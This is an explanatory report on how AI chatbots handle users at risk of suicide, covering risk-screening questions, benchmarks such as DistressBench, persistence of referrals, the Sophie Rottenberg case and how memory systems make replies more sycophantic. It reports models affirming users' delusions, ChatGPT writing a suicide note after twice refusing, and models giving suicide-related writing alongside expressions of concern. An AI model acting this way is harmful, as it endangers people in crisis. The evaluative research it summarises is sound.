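When the meaning is unclear, clinicians advise asking, in plain words, whether the person is thinking about killing themselves. Studies have not found that asking puts the idea in someone's head, a fear that leads many people to avoid the question. In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould, Marrocco and colleagues, 2005), 2,342 high school students in New York State were given a survey either with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, the students asked about suicide were no more distressed than the others and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. The same was true of students with depression or a previous suicide attempt. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts in any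 of them.

The New York result is encouraging for chatbots because the students answered a written survey, so asking about suicide was evidently safe even without a kind voice. However, such studies usually take place where a professional can follow up on a worrying answer. A chatbot that asks about suicide and then responds badly to a "yes" could still do harm.

Vague questions are a common failure at this step. "Are you okay?" is easy to answer with "I'm fine", and it can suggest that the listener would rather not know. In the conversations that Nepal and colleagues ran, 72.6% of first replies to a user who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts asked about the user's safety in some form. The rest, more than a quarter, gave a referral without asking about the danger.

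### Judging how immediate the danger is

A "yes" can mean anything from a passing wish to a plan for tonight. Clinicians often use the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale to tell these apart. In outline, its short version asks:

1. whether the person has wished to be dead or not to wake up
2. whether they have actually thought about killing themselves
3. whether they have thought about how
4. whether they have had some intention of acting on the thoughts
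5. whether they have worked out a plan that they intend to carry out
6. whether they have ever done, started or prepared anything to end their life, and if so, whether this was in the past three months.

The first two questions are about suicidal thoughts, and a yes to the third means the person is moving towards planning. Someone who answers no to the second question skips to the sixth. A yes to the fourth or fifth, or to the sixth if the behavior was recent, indicates high risk and calls for urgent human help.

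A chatbot can ask these questions, preferably one at a time, because six in a row would read like a form. It should then adapt its response to the answers. Current models do this only partly. Nepal and colleagues had a simulated user turn down every referral, and counted how many times each chatbot responded to a refusal with another referral. On this scale from 0 to 10, chatbots scored only 1.26 points higher when the user stated an intent to die than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. Stated intent had a much larger effect after the user changed the subject, when it made the odds that the chatbot brought up outside help again about ten times as high.

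### Caring without agreeing

Chatbot replies seldom lack warmth, but warmth can do harm when the user's distress involves a delusion, such as the belief that hurting themselves will complete a spiritual mission. Clinicians who treat psychosis recommend "non-collusive empathy", which means acknowledging the person's fear or pain without endorsing the belief, and steering them towards safety and care.

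In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) generated 4,200 conversations between six models and simulated users based on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Each simulated user had two versions, one with a delusional belief and one without. Both versions became distressed at the same pace and disclosed thoughts of harm in the last four of 16 turns, so any consistent difference in the models' replies should come from the delusion.

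In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion, but in only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the share fell from 37% to 11%. When the researchers told the models to rate the user's distress before replying, both models rated it about equally high with and without the delusion, so neither had failed to detect it.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 affirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, and they suggested help more often when a delusion was present. Claude was somewhat more dismissive of the user's feelings than GPT-5.5, so avoiding collusion can have a drawback. The models that failed worst were small ones that anyone can download. Their failures still matter, because a company can cheaply build a companion chatbot on such a model.

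Aquilina and colleagues suspect that accepting a user's premise for ten turns makes a model less likely to contradict it on the eleventh. Their data fit this explanation. In conversations involving a delusion, longer runs of accepting the user's premises were associated with fewer suggestions of help (a correlation of −0.44), while in conversations without one they were associated with slightly more (0.26). These correlations can't establish the cause, and weak safety training might separately lead a model to accept delusional premises and to suggest help less often.

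Telling the weaker models to assess distress first didn't stop them from affirming delusions. Only an instruction to check for delusions and then write a recommendation for the reply significantly reduced how often they did so, but the checks were unreliable. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the ordinary ones. A developer with this problem would probably do better to switch models than to keep adjusting the prompt.

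### Refusing the request without dismissing the person

Some requests are dangerous only because of who is making them. A novelist may need a farewell letter for a character, and someone in despair may ask for the same letter in almost the same words. Simulations by the nonprofit Transluce focused partly on such cases. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns from them so that its simulated users would write more like real ones. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that Transluce tested 77 model versions and that models often complied with requests for role-play or creative writing about the user's own death.

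According to Axios, Transluce found that care and harm increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then provide the suicide-related writing or help with practical preparations for death that they asked for. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to provide the material without expressing concern, but the user still receives it.

A chatbot can express concern about a user's distress and still carry out the user's request, probably because developers train these behaviours separately without teaching the model that distress can change whether it should comply. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND found that ChatGPT gave direct answers to high-risk questions 78% of the time. Yet it often avoided low-risk questions, such as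 where someone with suicidal thoughts could find help online. Euronews (2025) reported that all the chatbots in the study refused questions in the highest risk category.

When a user asks for a fictional suicide letter, a sensible rule would be for the chatbot to decline if the user has given signs that the letter may be their own. It should then explain why and ask how the user is doing. If the user is a novelist and not at risk, answering would take about half a minute. Refusing all dark fiction would fail novelists and people who find that writing about death helps them.

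### DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, is the most detailed recent test of whole replies. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. More than half of the conversations have three user messages, occasionally more, and the rest have one.

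Each conversation has its own list of criteria, about ten on average. A language model drafted most of the lists, and the clinicians then reworded nearly 90% of the drafted criteria and added many more. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 20. Three model judges vote on whether the chatbot's last reply meets each criterion, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met as a share of the total weight of all criteria. If the weights add up to 120 and the reply meets criteria worth 90, it scores 75%. The judges' votes matched clinicians' labels slightly better than the clinicians matched one another.

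These are the results for 12 of the models:

| Model | Developer | Score | Conversations with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 88.4% | 40.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 84.9% | 18.3% |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 78.5% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | 77.6% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 76.4% | 3.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 73.4% | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 71.6% | 2.2% |
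| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 71.4% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | DeepSeek | 69.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 68.9% | 1.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 58.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 41.2% | 0.2% |

Models did best at avoiding moralising and harmful content, where the median model met 98.2% and 94.5% of the weighted criteria, respectively. It met 85.2% of those on compassion and 82.5% of those on recognising the crisis, but only 70.3% on practical resources and 46.0% on de-escalation (calming the crisis). The average score was almost the same whether the user was planning suicide (70.0%) or only thinking about it (70.5%).

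In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it then missed at least one action that the clinicians had listed under resources. This is the paper's best-known number, and it is easy to misread as the share of conversations with no referral. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed action and found that the chatbot encouraged the user to contact some person or service in 94.5% of them. The other 5.5%, where it never did so, work out at about 2% of all the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis. More often, the chatbot gave general advice to seek help when the situation called for a particular service or safety step.

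The scoring method also explains part of the gap. Only the last reply counts, so a chatbot that gave a crisis line number in its first reply and talked about something else in its third gets no credit for it. This happened in about a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample. Whether the chatbot should have repeated the number is debatable.

Long replies also have an advantage because they have room to meet more criteria. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. It fell from first place to seventh when the team adjusted for length. The adjustment may penalize length too heavily, since a safety plan needs space, but 747 words is a lot to read in a crisis. The clinicians gave somewhat higher scores to replies they would have been willing to send, though they barely agreed with one another on which replies those were. The scores are a good measure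 of how much of the clinicians' list a reply covers, but a much weaker measure of how well it would help.

A further experiment showed 22 models their own replies, each beside a reply that met a criterion the model had missed, to test whether they could recognise what was missing and whether they judged the reply better with it. For criteria that made up 85.0% of the lost weight, the models could tell which reply met the criterion once they had read the criterion, but did not pick that reply as the better message. When the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of their explanations defended leaving it out. The experiment measured which finished reply a model prefers, so it can't explain why the original reply fell short. Skill may still be part of the problem, since in 300 conversations where a model did prefer the other reply and named what its own had lacked, its second attempt met the missed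 criterion only 53.2% of the time.

### When the user says no

People in crisis often turn down referrals. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that most people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide do not call it, and that people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. They therefore scripted their simulated user to refuse referrals up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you."

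The 17 chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user first refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at once, continuing through an average of 0.01 refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94, out of a maximum of ten. The researchers could compare a model with its predecessor in five product lines, and the newer model stopped sooner in all five. The reason is unknown. One possibility is that people who rate replies dislike repetition, so training discourages it.

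Neither extreme looks like good care. Gemini kept repeating the referral, but after the user changed the subject, it asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply during the refusals, but rarely mentioned anyone who could help. GPT-5.6 Luna came closer to doing both, sustaining 8.17 refusals and asking about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the change of subject.

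Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to get help, only 173 (2.0%) asked why the user was reluctant. Gatekeeper training treats this question as central to persuasion because the answer determines what to suggest next. Someone who once had a bad experience with a hotline might agree to text a cousin, and someone who is afraid of hospital might want to know what happens on a call.

Chatbots that dropped the subject sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support (the correlation between persistence and such replies was −0.80). The simulated user always refused in the same words and gave no reasons. The researchers also tested the models without the consumer apps' instructions and safety layers, so people who use ChatGPT or Gemini on their phones may get different replies.

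### Sophie Rottenberg

The case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025, shows what these failures can look like over months. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR story, draws on nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations. She used ChatGPT for recipes and cover letters, but also gave it a prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. Her human therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Two months before her death, she told her parents about her suicidal thoughts but presented the crisis as temporary.

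The chatbot's response to Rottenberg would have met several items on a checklist. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it called her brave and gave her a six-step plan that included professional help, a list of emergency contacts and the 988 crisis line. Her mother, Laura Reiley, thinks the advice was easy to ignore because it came as a long set of bullet points. Nobody knows whether Rottenberg ever contacted 988.

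According to Reiley, the chatbot never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said it answered Rottenberg's requests without responding to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking what they had been like that day and what had happened just before they came. She would also have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist, and she saw shame in the log that the chatbot missed. A chatbot can do all of this in conversation. It could have helped Rottenberg write the one sentence she needed to say to her therapist, or asked whether her parents were at home.

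It also wrote a suicide note when she asked a third time, after twice refusing to help with one.

A human therapist who learned of a serious danger could have acted outside the conversation, such as by calling the family. ChatGPT had no such option then, so getting help depended on what Rottenberg chose to do. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her distress in her relationships and might still be alive. That may be true, but Rottenberg might also have told nobody, and we can't tell from one case which would have happened. Because the model dates from 2024 or early 2025, the log is better evidence of what to look for than of how ChatGPT behaves today.

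### The dispute over referral

Experts disagree about how quickly a chatbot should hand someone over to a human. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to reach a human trained in assessing suicide risk. A chatbot can't tell whether the person has gone quiet because they feel better, and it can't send anyone to check on them. On this view, a longer conversation with the chatbot means more time before anyone who could help knows about the danger.

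Kaveladze and colleagues argue that the chatbot should behave more like a trained community helper by asking directly about risk, staying with the person while they look for a next step they can take, and offering to practise a call to a crisis line. A stock message can't do these things, and it may put people off confiding again. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) likewise warns that withdrawing can feel like abandonment and discourage people from seeking help.

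Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and interviewed 16 mental health experts. People had turned to a chatbot because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening someone they knew. The experts stressed that contact with other people is essential. To reconcile the users' accounts with the experts' view, Ajmani and colleagues draw on a theory that people prepare for a change before they make it. A user who isn't ready to phone anyone may be ready to decide whom they would phone. A good response helps them make that decision while calming any urge to harm themselves.

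This evidence is thin. The respondents had volunteered through a mental health charity, and people who died could not take part. All ten researchers behind the survey also co-wrote the paper arguing for empowerment, so the two papers are not independent. Two of that paper's other co-authors work for LivingWorks, a company that provides the kind of training used as a model in that paper.

Kaveladze and colleagues report that most survey respondents wanted as much help as possible, including referrals to outside resources. Users object when a referral replaces the conversation. Crisis lines reduce immediate risk for people who call them, but Ajmani and colleagues note that few people call when a number appears without any context.

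Current models seem to shut conversations down with a referral less often than the critics suggest. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal. But some systems cut people off by accident. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in up to 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter between the model and the tester. This happened in 34.2% of attempts where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Fable 5.1 returned empty replies much less often, and the consumer app may not have had the problem.

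The more serious objection to Kaveladze and colleagues is that a chatbot that stays in the conversation may become a substitute for people. They want it to avoid encouraging over-reliance and to recommend emergency care even when the user objects. Yet the chatbots that dropped the referral soonest also acted as supporters most often. Rottenberg talked to her chatbot for months, and it did not get her to confide fully in anyone.

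Both sides want the person to reach another human, but they disagree about whether more conversation with a chatbot makes that likelier. Nobody has measured this. A trial could give some people only an immediate referral, give others a referral followed by a conversation about what is stopping them from contacting someone, and compare how many in each group do so. Until there is such evidence, the chatbot should refer early and keep talking. If the person has a plan or means to act soon, the conversation should focus mainly on getting another human involved.

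### Handing over to a person

Some products now do more than give users a crisis line number. In May 2026, OpenAI added an optional feature called Trusted Contact to ChatGPT. According to MPR News, the user names a contact in advance, who must agree to the role. If the system detects talk of suicide or self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out to them first. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation. If they see a serious safety concern, the contact gets a brief message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message does not include what the user wrote.

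The warning gives the user a chance to speak to the contact first, and the human review should prevent many false alarms. But the contact is notified only if the user set up the feature, the contact accepted, the conversation took place on the same account, and both the software and the reviewers recognised the danger. Wilcox calls the feature a small step in the right direction. She points out that a user can switch accounts, and that it could add to the user's distress if the chosen person declines the invitation.

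It is hard to say whether the feature would have helped Rottenberg. Her parents already knew that something was wrong, and a message could have told them that the danger hadn't passed. But she was hiding how bad things were, and people who do that may not name a contact. Companies would probably reach more of them by offering the feature when users create an account, before they have anything to hide.

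OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures on how many people have turned it on or how often it has sent a message. Evidence on referrals to crisis lines is also limited. OpenAI says that ChatGPT connects people to local services, and Anthropic told Axios that it uses classifiers to detect signs of crisis and show sources of support in real time. Neither company said in these statements how many people then call a crisis line. Chatbots can also give the wrong number, as some purpose-built tools did when they gave American numbers to users in other countries.

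Wilcox would like a trained human to join the user's conversation with the chatbot. The user would not have to start again with a stranger on another service, but would need to know in advance that someone might read what they wrote. This would take a large but conceivable number of staff. The estimate based on OpenAI's figures is that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT. If that is right, spending ten minutes with each would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time counsellors. Longer conversations, night shifts and dozens of languages would require more.

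## Deciding what the chatbot remembers

Someone who tells a chatbot on Monday that they want to die may come back on Thursday for help with a cover letter. The chatbot can connect the two conversations only if the product saves information from the first, so developers have to decide what to keep, in what form and for how long.

### Four ways to carry information forward

The simplest method, keeping the whole conversation in the context window, is more practical than it sounds. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 students at US colleges each use a chatbot for two weeks in one continuous conversation. This came to about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per student, and some models can read more than a million. But models can fail on very long conversations. When given the students' conversations, Llama 4 Scout produced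 gibberish for 38% of them.

Most chatbots also let people start new conversations, so the product needs a way to carry information from one to the next. It can have a model summarise each conversation in a paragraph. It can use saved memory, where a model records separate facts as short notes, such as "Has a sister called Ana". Or it can search past conversations for passages that resemble the new message and add the closest matches to the model's input.

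Many products combine these methods. For *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built a test assistant based on outsiders' reconstructions of how commercial chatbots handle memory. After each session, the assistant could add or delete notes. Before each reply, the software gave the model up to 6,144 tokens of saved information, starting with a core profile of the user, followed by summaries of recent sessions and then notes on particular topics. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), commercial assistants increasingly use a simpler design that puts the saved notes into the system prompt of every new conversation. The model then receives a note about the user's divorce even when the user only wants a soup recipe.

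### The case for memory

The most obvious benefit of memory is that users don't have to repeat themselves. A woman whose brother died in May shouldn't have to explain every week who he was, and someone who has described an assault once may not be able to face describing it again. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a study of a stress management chatbot, lists forgetting among users' complaints. It also cites research in which memory improved conversations across several sessions and led people to disclose more to public health chatbots. Disclosing more helps people only if the chatbot responds well to what they say.

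A stronger argument for memory is that it keeps a record of earlier risk. OpenAI points out that a request may look harmless to a chatbot that can't recall subtle signs of danger from an earlier conversation. The Columbia scale includes a question about past suicide attempts. A chatbot without memory has to ask it again every time, and a person who answered honestly once may not do so again.

### What happens to a mistaken note

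Suppose a woman writes "Dan never listens to me" to a chatbot after a row about the washing-up. The chatbot suggests that they may both be tired. Ten minutes later she adds that Dan is usually kind and that she'll talk to him tomorrow. The system makes a mistake later, when it turns this conversation into notes.

1. **Extraction.** A model looks for lasting facts about the user and writes "Her partner, Dan, doesn't listen to her." It leaves out the row, the chatbot's reply and her later remark.
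2. **Storage.** The system saves the note without a date or any sign that this was her opinion, next to "Allergic to penicillin".
3. **Retrieval.** Six weeks later she asks how to tell Dan about her panic attacks. The note mentions Dan, so the software selects it.
4. **Reuse.** The model now has the note as background and suggests telling a friend first, since Dan tends to dismiss her feelings. She replies, "Maybe you're right", and the system saves a second note: "Doesn't feel safe confiding in her partner."

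She may start to believe this herself. When a chatbot guesses wrong because it didn't ask a question, the user can correct it immediately. Here, the wrong advice appears six weeks after the mistake, and she has no reason to connect it with an argument about dishes.

Errors at the extraction step are common. When Min and colleagues had a model extract facts from real people's chats to build simulated users, two researchers judged only 83.6% of a sample to be faithful to the conversation. They used an older open model, and the two researchers often disagreed. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues found that notes gave a user's claim more authority than the user had in 38.8% of runs, and dropped its source in 25.0%. A support chatbot's notes would contain many inferred emotions, intentions and relationships, which *FTA-Mem* (2026), a paper proposing a memory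 design for long conversations, describes as especially ambiguous.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that memory systems retrieved notes even when they had nothing to do with the user's question. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention measures how heavily a model weights each piece of text in its calculations. The higher attention doesn't prove that the notes changed the answers, but it is consistent with the errors the team saw.

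### How wrong notes could multiply

If one wrong note can produce a second, the second can produce a third. Suppose, as an invented example, that each wrong note leads to an average of 0.15 new ones per session. One wrong note would grow to an average of 1.15 after one session, 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.32 after two, and about 16 after twenty.

Now suppose a review after each session removes 20% of the wrong notes, old and new. Each session then multiplies the number by 1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92, and after twenty sessions the average is about 0.2. In symbols, with $g$ for growth per session, $d$ for the share the review removes and $s$ for the number of sessions, one wrong note becomes

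$$N_s = \big[(1+g)(1-d)\big]^s$$

| Sessions | No review | Review removes 10% | Review removes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The number of wrong notes shrinks only if $d$ is larger than $g/(1+g)$, which is about 13% here. A review that catches 10% of the errors only slows their growth. With the 20% review, at least four out of five users who started with one wrong note would have none left after twenty sessions. The review has to find the wrong notes, because deleting a random fifth of all notes each session would leave only about 1% of the original correct ones after twenty sessions ($0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$).

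Real notes wouldn't multiply forever, because the number of possible mistakes about Dan is limited. They may not multiply at all unless the user encourages it. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a mixture of correct and misleading notes, asked three rounds of related questions and saved each answer as a new note. The questions covered seven fields, including mental health. The mental health questions included cases where a tentative impression comes to be treated as a diagnosis, or where past reassurance leads the model to play down new symptoms.

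On the 108 question-and-answer cases, the share of misled answers averaged 76% in the first round and 75% in the third. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers, the share rose from 76% to 86%. Because the misleading notes were planted, the high starting level doesn't show how often answers would be misled in ordinary use. The difference between the two trends is more informative, and it isn't reassuring for emotional support, where people naturally thank a chatbot for taking their side.

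### Whether memory makes chatbots more agreeable

Jain and colleagues used their students' conversations to test this. They asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each prompt ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" A model judge counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the person asking was at fault in any way. The models answered with no history, with a student's whole conversation, or with a memory profile (notes distilled from that conversation).

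| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with the whole conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

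The paper gives the increases as 45%, 33% and 16%, but these are percentage points. For example, the share of Gemini's replies that found no fault rose from about 30% to about 75%.

The notes oddly had a larger effect than the conversations they came from, at least in the first three models. Jain and colleagues suspect the instruction to personalise that accompanied the notes, and it probably did contribute. Even unrelated, machine-written conversations raised the rate by 5 to 15 points in three of the models, so part of the effect doesn't depend on information about the user. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that a model can be given a profile without becoming more agreeable. However, the team built its own simple memory system, so the figures may not match those of commercial products.

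Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked for the step that causes the problem. Their benchmark, MIST, consists of simulated conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief. They ran these conversations through three commercial memory systems, then asked a question about the same subject in a new conversation. They measured how often a model that answered correctly without any history switched to the user's mistaken answer.

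On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation. With saved notes, it switched 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2% of the time, depending on the memory system. On science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. Relationship advice is much more like a moral dilemma than a chemistry question, so the larger increase is probably the better guide to emotional support conversations.

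Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, the step that turns conversations into notes. In a further test on the moral dilemmas, models given the same plain prompt switched 27.7% of the time with notes and 12.6% with the full conversation. The notes tended to keep the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the system that gave the worst results, models switched almost as often when the assistant had challenged the user (42.1%) as when it had supported them (43.7%). The wording around the notes also matters, since the rate rose from 12.6% to 21.4% when the team put the full conversation inside the prompt normally used for memories.

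Mao and colleagues tested personal agents, programs that do tasks for a user and write their own notes as they go. In each of 1,600 tasks, a simulated user made a claim in one chat. In a new chat, the agent then answered three questions to which the claim could be relevant. Only the agent's notes carried over from the first chat. Across 16 models, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it, and in 35.6% where it hadn't.

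The note may not explain the whole difference, because a claim that a model readily accepts is more likely to be saved and also more likely to reappear without a note. But the gap was still 28.4 points when runs of the same task were compared. The newest models did better, at 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without one. Agents also rarely saved claims that users presented as personal opinions (23% of the time in one agent program and 7% in the other), so many remarks like the one about Dan would never become notes.

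### Personal details in the wrong place

Notes can also distort answers about unrelated subjects. For PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models questions, each with a short list of notes (ten on average). Half of the 400 risky items tested whether an irrelevant note distorted the answer, and the other half tested whether the model deferred to the user's recorded beliefs. The median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant notes and 97.8% for deference.

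These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail. They also counted an item as failed if any of three replies failed, so a model that failed at random on a third of its replies would fail 70% of the items. The benchmark is better for comparing models than for estimating how often they fail in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 failed 4% of the first kind and 59% of the second, while Grok 4 failed 86% and 100%.

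OP-Bench tested models on 1,700 items about irrelevant personal references, sycophancy and repetition, and found that they scored 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without it. Some drop was inevitable, since a chatbot that knows nothing about the user has no personal details to bring up inappropriately. The more elaborate memory systems tended to do worse than a simple search.

An irrelevant detail in a recipe is only a nuisance, but a chatbot could ruin someone's day by mentioning their miscarriage while helping them with a birthday speech.

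### How far this applies to emotional support

The exact percentages from these tests shouldn't be applied to support conversations. Most of the tests have an answer that the researchers could defend as right, but a statement like "My father never loved me" can't be scored that way, and agreeing with a user is sometimes what a good listener would do. Jain and colleagues also left out romantic conflicts such as infidelity, because they were pairing the same questions with many different students' histories.

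The mechanism probably carries over, since an extraction step that drops the context of a moral claim will also drop the context of a complaint about a partner. Support is harder in one respect, because a system can check a note about caffeine and headaches against medical sources, but not a note about whether Dan listens. People who are depressed also tend to describe themselves and their lives more bleakly than they would on a better day. A note that records "Nobody would miss her" as a fact could do harm months later.

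Tests that use mental health histories are only starting to appear. *ES-MemEval* (2026) follows 18 users through emotional support sessions and checks whether models can recall facts, put events in order, notice contradictions and decline to answer when they lack information. These skills are necessary, but the benchmark isn't designed to measure whether remembering does harm.

Min and colleagues came closer by building simulated users from the chat histories of 22 real people and running 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. In two-thirds of the simulations, a crisis of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety occurred after 30 sessions. In half of those, the user brought it up again later. The assistant, which ran on Gemma 4 31B, could use its notes throughout.

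The chatbot's advice was rarely wrong in itself, and model judges found clearly unhelpful behaviour in only 1.8% of sessions after a crisis. Timing was a bigger problem, because in conversations about a crisis, 7.4% of its advice (such as a long-term plan for someone still shaken) came before the user was ready for it, compared with 2.3% in similar calm stretches. The figure was 18.4% when a user came back to the crisis without having made progress.

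The assistant also left out much of what clinicians expected, most often following up and planning next steps. In the simulations about suicidal thoughts, the omission rate was 59.3% when the user never returned to the crisis and 30.8% when they did. So giving a chatbot a dated record of a crisis doesn't ensure that it uses the record well. Every simulation included memory, so the study can't show whether the same assistant would have done better or worse without it.

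### Choosing what to store

The most reliable way to prevent harm from a bad note is for the chatbot never to save it. Mao and colleagues found that, with one of the newer models in one agent program, a strong instruction against saving users' claims cut the share of runs in which the agent saved one from 22.8% to 14.2%. Later reliance on the claims fell from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same as in runs where the agent had saved nothing. A weaker warning had much less effect.

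The developer of a support chatbot could go further and use an allowlist, which lets the chatbot save only certain kinds of notes. Min and colleagues' assistant used one to keep out incidental remarks. A sensible list for a support chatbot would leave out passing moods, diagnoses the model has inferred and opinions about other people.

That last rule would rightly exclude "Dan doesn't listen", but a chatbot must remember that a user's partner hit her. The list could allow events the user reported but exclude general judgements about someone's character. For example, the chatbot would store "She said in April that Dan had hit her" rather than "Dan is abusive". The first note is more accurate and more useful, because the chatbot can ask whether he has hit her again.

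### Dates, sources and both sides of the conversation

When the system does save something about Dan, the note could read "3 March, after an argument, said Dan never listens. Later that evening, said he is usually kind." This takes more space, but a model given the note six weeks later is less likely to treat either remark as a settled fact.

Bensal and colleagues tested ways to keep more context with Mem0. Replacing its notes with summaries of both sides of the conversation cut the rate of mistaken answers on moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 12.8%. Extracting notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's cut the rate to 20.3%, but those notes often attributed the assistant's correction to the user. Both changes slightly improved factual recall on a separate test. The summaries are promising for support chatbots, but the tested version couldn't update old ones, so contradictions would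 build up over months.

An easier remedy is to tell the model that notes may be opinions or mistakes. This cut the MIST figure to 26.5%, with a small loss of recall. In tests by Mao and colleagues, telling the agent to treat every note as unverified reduced reliance on saved claims from 36.3% to 27.8% when the later questions stayed on the same subject, the best result of the three corrections they compared. This could be a problem in a purpose-built tool if the model became equally doubtful about a note recording a user's earlier suicide attempt.

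Dates matter most in notes about suicide attempts. An attempt last month calls for a different response than one twenty years ago, and the chatbot can't tell them apart without a date.

### Letting users see and correct their notes

People should at least know that a chatbot keeps notes on them, as *FTA-Mem* recommends for emotional support. Jain and colleagues suggest showing the user's profile at the top of the screen and marking which details influenced each reply. The woman in the example could then see why the chatbot predicts that Dan would dismiss her, and delete the note.

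The timing and method of a user's correction matter. In MIST, if a user accepted the assistant's correction during the original conversation, mistaken answers with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Mao and colleagues had users take back a claim after the agent might already have saved it, which lowered reliance on the claim only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to edit or delete the note itself lowered it to 30.3%. The two studies differ in many ways, but the contrast is likely because an early correction can be included in the note, while a later one has to counteract a note that is already saved. Apps should therefore let users delete notes with a button instead of relying on them to correct the chatbot in conversation.

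Letting users review the list of what the chatbot remembers has limits. A depressed user might leave the entry "Has no real friends" because it feels true. A list of one's worst nights is also painful to read, and dangerous if a controlling partner sees it. The list should be easy to find, but the app shouldn't open with it, and the most sensitive entries could require a password.

Software can do some of the reviewing. Xie and colleagues gave models a tool for correcting their own notes, which cut the share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers that were misled from 67% to 19% in the first round. Safety instructions alone reduced it only to 46%. But in these cases the models could also check facts on the web, which wouldn't help with most notes about someone's private life.

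### Forgetting and filtering

A system can also keep a note but use it less, though PersistBench shows that this is difficult. One method gave the models only notes that were close enough in meaning to the question. With a strict threshold, failures caused by irrelevant notes fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but the models failed to make full use of helpful notes 97% of the time, up from 20%. When a second model selected the notes, failures caused by irrelevant notes fell to 31% and sycophancy hardly changed.

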